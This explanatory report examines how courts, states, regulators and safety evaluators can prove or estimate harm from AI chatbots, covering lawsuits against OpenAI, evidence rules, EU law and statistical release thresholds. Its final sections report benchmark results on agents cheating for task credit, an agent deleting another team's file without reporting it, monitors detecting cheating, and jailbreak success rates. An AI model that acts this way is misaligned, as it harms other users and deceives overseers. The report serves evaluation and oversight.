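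The plaintiff's feeds were unlike anyone else's, but she based her case on the platforms' design rather than on particular posts. The jury found that the companies had negligently designed the platforms in ways that encouraged addictive use, according to Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). Focusing on design also helped her avoid Section 230, a federal law that protects platforms from many claims over what their users post. Chatbot plaintiffs may have less need to avoid Section 230 this way, since the company's own model writes the replies.

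The jury still had to decide whether the design had harmed this particular woman. It found that the design had contributed substantially to her harm, though not necessarily as the only cause. That standard would help users whose psychosis also had other causes, such as drugs. But the verdict settles causation for only one person, and Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable*, report thousands of similar lawsuits.

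The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). In late October, Meta settled with another young plaintiff during a trial (Claims Journal, *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression*, 2026).

Settlements like this make test trials harder to interpret. If companies settle the cases they expect to lose, the verdicts that remain will make the claims look weaker than they are. Even if the cases were chosen at random, ten trials would leave a lot of uncertainty. If plaintiffs won six of them, the 95% confidence interval for their success rate would run from 26% to 88%.

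The main chatbot proceeding is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, No. 5431, in California state court. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought together twelve lawsuits in February. Seven came from the plaintiffs who led the request, four over deaths and three over users' own injuries. Their lawyers argued that common issues predominate "despite individual differences" because the cases involve the same product and even the same version. They blame shared design features for the harm, including memory, sycophancy and humanlike mannerisms.

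OpenAI supported the request, while the plaintiffs in two of the lawsuits, including Adam Raine's father, opposed it. Coordination can slow cases already under way, and the order paused all twelve until the court assigned a judge. In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists OpenAI and Microsoft as defendants.

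The February order shows that a court can handle very different conversations together, but it doesn't establish that the conversations caused the injuries or that the plaintiffs could form a class. It also doesn't help people who never sue. Handling cases together is probably still the most realistic approach for severe injuries, because plaintiffs can share the evidence about the company and use their own logs and medical records to prove what is specific to their own cases.

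### Getting the evidence past the judge

In federal court, experts can't present an analysis to a jury unless the judge finds it reliable enough. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show it is more likely than not that the testimony rests on sufficient facts and a reliable method, and that the expert applied the method reliably. Following *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), judges often ask whether anyone has tested the method and how often it goes wrong.

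A random sample should pass this test easily if the expert discloses which records were missing. An expert who used a language model for grading would also have to report the model's error rates. An expert who relied on simulated users should find it easier to defend a comparison of two chatbot versions than an estimate of how many people were harmed.

A party might also try to offer an AI system's analysis without calling an expert, which would leave nobody to question about its mistakes. The federal judiciary proposed Rule 707 to deal with this and published it for comment in August 2025. The rule would hold such evidence to the same reliability standards as an expert's testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. It isn't in force and couldn't take effect before December 2027.

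Rule 707 probably wouldn't cover an ordinary chat log that a family offers to show what a chatbot told their son, because the log is a record of events, not an expert analysis. The rule would cover a language model's conclusion that the chatbot had made him delusional, if nobody testified to support that conclusion. Neither federal rule applies to the California proceeding against OpenAI, where the judge will screen experts under state law.

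## What proof do regulators and safety evaluators need?

Someone who sues over a psychotic episode has to prove what a chatbot did to one person. A state can sometimes win by proving that the maker misled the public about the chatbot. A safety evaluator has to judge a model before it has hurt anyone, so there are no injuries to count. The decision each faces determines how precisely they need to know the rate of harm.

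### What the states have to prove

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. The eight states share lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). They mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming without basis that ChatGPT was safe. They want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). OpenAI responded that it has built strong protections for young users and that "no system can be perfect" (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026).

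None of these states needs a certified class, because none is asking to represent a group of users as private plaintiffs do. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) relies on a state law that lets the attorney general enforce consumer protection rules in the public interest. Under that law, a court can fine a company up to $10,000 for each willful violation. The fine punishes the company rather than compensating particular users, so Florida can seek it without identifying everyone ChatGPT hurt. Florida also seeks damages for negligence, which requires it to prove that OpenAI's carelessness caused injuries.

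A deception case avoids much of the problem of varying outputs, because ChatGPT's advertisements, unlike its replies, are fixed texts that a judge can read. In Florida, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. Florida is challenging, among other statements, the claim that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing. The state alleges that OpenAI moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day, and tested the model for one week instead of several months. If so, the claim about testing could be misleading even if GPT-4o had never given a harmful reply. Florida could prove the rushed testing with schedules, emails and testimony instead of millions of chats.

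A violation is willful if the company knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair. Florida quotes OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give "advice on committing crimes". This is good evidence of knowledge, although OpenAI can reply that it published the warning itself. A company's internal estimates could also help the state, because even an estimate too rough to establish how common a harm is may prove that the company knew about it.

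The state may need to give the court at least a rough idea of how often the model gives dangerous replies, because few reasonable people take "safe" to mean that nothing ever goes wrong. Calling the model "safe" would be misleading if one reply in ten were dangerous, but probably not if one in ten billion were.

The fine also depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted each misleading advertisement as one violation, 50 advertisements would cost OpenAI at most $500,000. If it counted each user who saw them as one violation, a million users would bring the maximum to $10 billion. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) puts the potential penalties in the billions.

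In September, Florida also asked for a temporary injunction, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer*. An injunction concerns a company's future conduct, so evidence about old versions of a product is less useful. Several of the most shocking conversations in Florida's complaint, including Adam Raine's, were with GPT-4o. These conversations can support a fine for past conduct, but to justify changes to ChatGPT now, the state should show that newer models have similar faults.

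### Deception and unfairness

Florida's rules resemble those of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law nationally. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement, a company's statement, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. If the company is targeting children, the FTC asks how a reasonable child would understand the message. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

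The FTC also requires companies to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before making them, which can shift much of the testing to the company. If a chatbot's maker advertises that its product handles mental health crises safely, the FTC can ask for the tests behind the claim rather than measure the failure rate itself. A test with a thousand conversations and no failures might support a modest claim, but not a claim that failures are rarer than one in a million.

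Unfairness doesn't require a false statement. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, consumers can't reasonably avoid that injury, and benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Each part raises a different question about a chatbot:

- **Substantial injury.** A small harm to a large number of people can be enough, so a company can't defend itself just by pointing out that 99.998% of conversations are harmless. Purely emotional or speculative harm usually doesn't count.
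- **Reasonable avoidance.** A user can double-check a date but may have no way to notice that a chatbot is feeding a delusion. The company can point to its warnings, which will probably help it more with adults than with children.
- **Benefits.** The comparison should be with the benefits of the practice, such as launching without age checks, not with those of the whole product.

Florida pleads a similar test but argues that the harms outweigh "any benefits of ChatGPT use", which is much harder to prove than it needs to be. Hundreds of millions of people find ChatGPT useful, but far fewer would lose anything if OpenAI tested a new model for another month.

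### How often does ChatGPT cause harm, according to Florida?

Florida's complaint contains many percentages, but none is an estimate of how often ChatGPT harms its users.

| Florida's evidence | Where it comes from | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| About 45% of chatbot answers about the news misrepresent it | The EBU and BBC study of four chatbots | How ChatGPT answers the questions people usually ask |
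| ChatGPT says "yes" about ten times as often as "no" | The Washington Post's analysis of 47,000 conversations | How often "yes" was wrong or harmful |
| In 90% of cases, chatbots supported a depressed teenager's plan to stay in her room for a month | Psychiatrist Andrew Clark's tests with invented teenagers | How often real teenagers get such a reply |
| 13% of teenagers who use chatbots encountered suicidal messages | A Florida Atlantic University survey | Which chatbot sent them, and what they said |
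| ChatGPT agreed with one user in 86% of messages | The logs of Allan Brooks, who developed a delusion about mathematics | How ChatGPT treats everyone else |

The survey comes closest to showing how many people are affected, because it counts teenagers rather than replies. But it covers chatbots in general and relies on teenagers' memories. Clark tested ten chatbots, so his 90% means that nine of them supported the plan, not that nine in ten conversations went wrong.

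The complaint also cites the MIT and OpenAI trial, which found that people who used ChatGPT for longer were lonelier. This is weak evidence that longer use causes loneliness, because participants chose how long to chat.

Another study in the complaint, a randomized trial, found that people who used AI to work out what was wrong with them did no better than people who didn't. When two users described nearly identical symptoms of a brain hemorrhage, the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The trial is strong evidence against advertising that presents ChatGPT as a reliable guide to health. It is weak evidence that AI causes extra injuries, because that claim would require showing that AI made people's decisions worse on average.

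These gaps may not matter much for the deception claims, since the state can rely on what OpenAI said and knew. They matter more for unfairness, because a court can't easily weigh an injury against a benefit without knowing roughly how many people are injured.

### What authorities can demand from a company

States can get much better evidence than Florida had when it sued. In June 2026, 42 states subpoenaed OpenAI for information about advertising, how it keeps users engaged, its treatment of minors and older people, and sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that OpenAI said it was cooperating. The FTC can also order companies to answer questions without first accusing them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask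 seven companies, including OpenAI, how they test and monitor AI companions.

The European Union goes further by requiring some companies to look for harm themselves. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and have been designated as very large by the European Commission. At least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect, these companies must assess the systemic risks of their services, including serious harm to mental health, children and fundamental rights. They must consider how severe and likely each risk is, reduce it and pay for an independent audit. A company that doesn't do this properly breaks the law even if nobody can prove an injury, and the Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

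X is a designated platform, so these rules also cover what Grok does there. In January 2026, after Grok produced what researchers estimated were millions of sexualized images, the Commission began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok's features. The rules apply less clearly to stand-alone chatbots. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature in 2025, well above the threshold for designation, but a designation based on search might not cover ChatGPT's other uses.

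Article 40 of the Digital Services Act also lets independent researchers request a designated company's internal data. They apply to a national regulator, which checks that they are independent of commercial interests, can keep the data secure and need it to study systemic risks in the EU. The Commission's detailed rules, in force since October 2025, let researchers ask for records of what individual users saw and for the results of A/B tests. For a chatbot, such data could show whether one version harmed more people than another. A company can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or create a security risk.

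So that investigators have records to examine, the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk AI systems to build in automatic logging, keep the logs for at least six months and monitor how their systems perform after release. Providers will also have to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

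These logging rules will be less useful for chatbots than they sound. A general chatbot isn't automatically a high-risk system, and the law requires a log of relevant events, not necessarily the text of every reply. Six months of logs also wouldn't cover the whole of a delusion that develops over a year.

Separate rules already require developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties, and it can demand documents or access to a model for testing.

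| Who is asking | What they can get | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor with no legal powers | Replies to the auditor's own prompts, donated chats and public posts | The company can block access |
| US state or the FTC | Internal documents, data and sworn testimony | The company may have deleted the records |
| Researcher approved under the Digital Services Act | Internal data for an approved study | Only designated services are covered |
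| European Commission | Risk assessments, internal data and access to powerful models | Its powers depend on which law covers the product |

A random sample of conversations is probably the most valuable evidence an authority can demand for estimating a harm rate. The authority would specify how the sample is drawn, and the conversations would be linked by user and include the system prompts and memories that shaped the replies. An outside auditor can't get this from any number of test accounts. But legal power is of limited use if the records no longer exist, as the copyright plaintiffs found with OpenAI's deleted chats.

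### Setting a limit before release

An evaluator deciding whether to release a model can start with the number of failures they would tolerate in a year. The imaginary chatbot has 52 billion conversations a year. If the evaluator would accept 5.2 million cases of excessive flattery, the tolerable rate is 1 in 10,000. For a much graver failure, the evaluator might accept no more than 100 cases, or 1 in 520 million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 1.6 billion test conversations without a single failure. Direct testing can't provide that assurance, so evaluators have to rely on forecasts, extra safeguards and monitoring after release.

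When direct testing is feasible, the evaluator should compare the maximum allowed failure rate with the upper confidence bound, which is roughly the highest rate consistent with the results. Suppose the true rate must be below 10 failures per 100,000 conversations. A model that fails twice in 50,000 tests has a measured rate of 4 per 100,000, but the 95% upper bound is 12.6, so the evaluator can't approve it yet. Four failures in 100,000 tests give the same measured rate but an upper bound of 9.2, which is below the limit.

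This rule can delay an acceptable model (a false alarm) or release an unacceptable one (a missed harm). The table gives the chance of a false alarm for an acceptable model with a true rate of 4 per 100,000, and the chance of a missed harm for an unacceptable one with a true rate of 10 per 100,000.

| Test conversations | Most failures allowed | Chance of delaying the good model | Chance of releasing the bad model |
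|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 0 | 70% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 4 | 37% | 3% |
| 200,000 | 12 | 6% | 4% |

The rule keeps the chance of releasing the bad model at 5% or less whatever the size of the test, so larger tests mainly prevent false alarms. This gives developers a good reason to pay for more testing.

The right balance depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose delaying a good model costs $10 million and releasing a bad one costs $190 million, including the harm to users. If p is the chance that the model is bad, the expected cost is 190p million dollars for releasing it and 10(1 − p) million for delaying it. Releasing is cheaper if p is below 10/200, or 5%. If a bad release would cost $990 million, p has to be below 1%.

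p depends partly on what share of the models developers submit are bad, so passing a test with 95% confidence doesn't mean that p is 5%. If half the candidates are bad, about 4.5% of those that pass the 100,000-conversation test will be bad, which is acceptable in the cheaper case but not in the more expensive one. If a tenth are bad, the figure is about 0.5%, which is acceptable in both.

The upper bound also assumes that the grader notices every failure. If it catches only 80%, the bound rises from 9.2 to 11.4, and the model no longer passes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to detect cheating by AI models and checked it against cases that people had identified. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* treats the resulting rates as lower bounds, because the monitor may have missed some cases. Such rates can prove that a model cheats, but an evaluator needs an upper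 bound to approve a release.

Evaluators also need to know how many times a developer has run the test. A bad model has only a 3% chance of passing the test with 100,000 conversations, but if its developer can run that test ten times, with new conversations each time, the chance that the model passes at least once is about 26%.

### Cheating in 25 scenarios

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One test measures reward hacking, which means cheating to get credit for a task. Averaged over 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a figure of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one case, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file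 another team was still using and didn't report it.

These results are good evidence that Gemini 3.8 Flash is more inclined to cheat than GPT-6.2 Astra, because both faced the same scenarios and the gap is very large. Small gaps, such as the one between Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored slightly worse at 1.1%, are less informative because Gray Swan ran each version of a scenario only five times. An agent that cheats 1% of the time in one version has a 95% chance of showing no cheating in five runs.

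The scores don't measure how often the agents cheat at work. Gray Swan chose the scenarios to reveal cheating, and the average weights them equally, however often such situations occur. If 1 real task in 1,000 offered a similar opportunity, and agents took it as often as they do in the tests but never cheated otherwise, Gemini 3.8 Flash would cheat in about 63 of every 100,000 tasks and GPT-6.2 Astra in about 1. If 1 task in 20 did, the figures would be 3,140 and 40. The ranking would be the same, but the rates would be 50 times higher. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private so that developers can't train models on them, but this makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic the test is.

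An evaluator worried about one determined attacker should set a limit on how likely each attacker is to succeed, not each attempt. In Gray Swan's tests of attempts to get help with chemical weapons, attackers got past GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards in 1.4% of attempts. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 76% chance of succeeding at least once.

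A developer could use Gray Swan's cheating test as a condition for release, for example by requiring a new model to score no worse than the last one. But if the developer advertised that its agent cheats only 0.8% of the time, without mentioning the test's 25 scenarios, customers could easily mistake the test score for the rate they should expect. A regulator could then reasonably ask whether the advertisement was deceptive.
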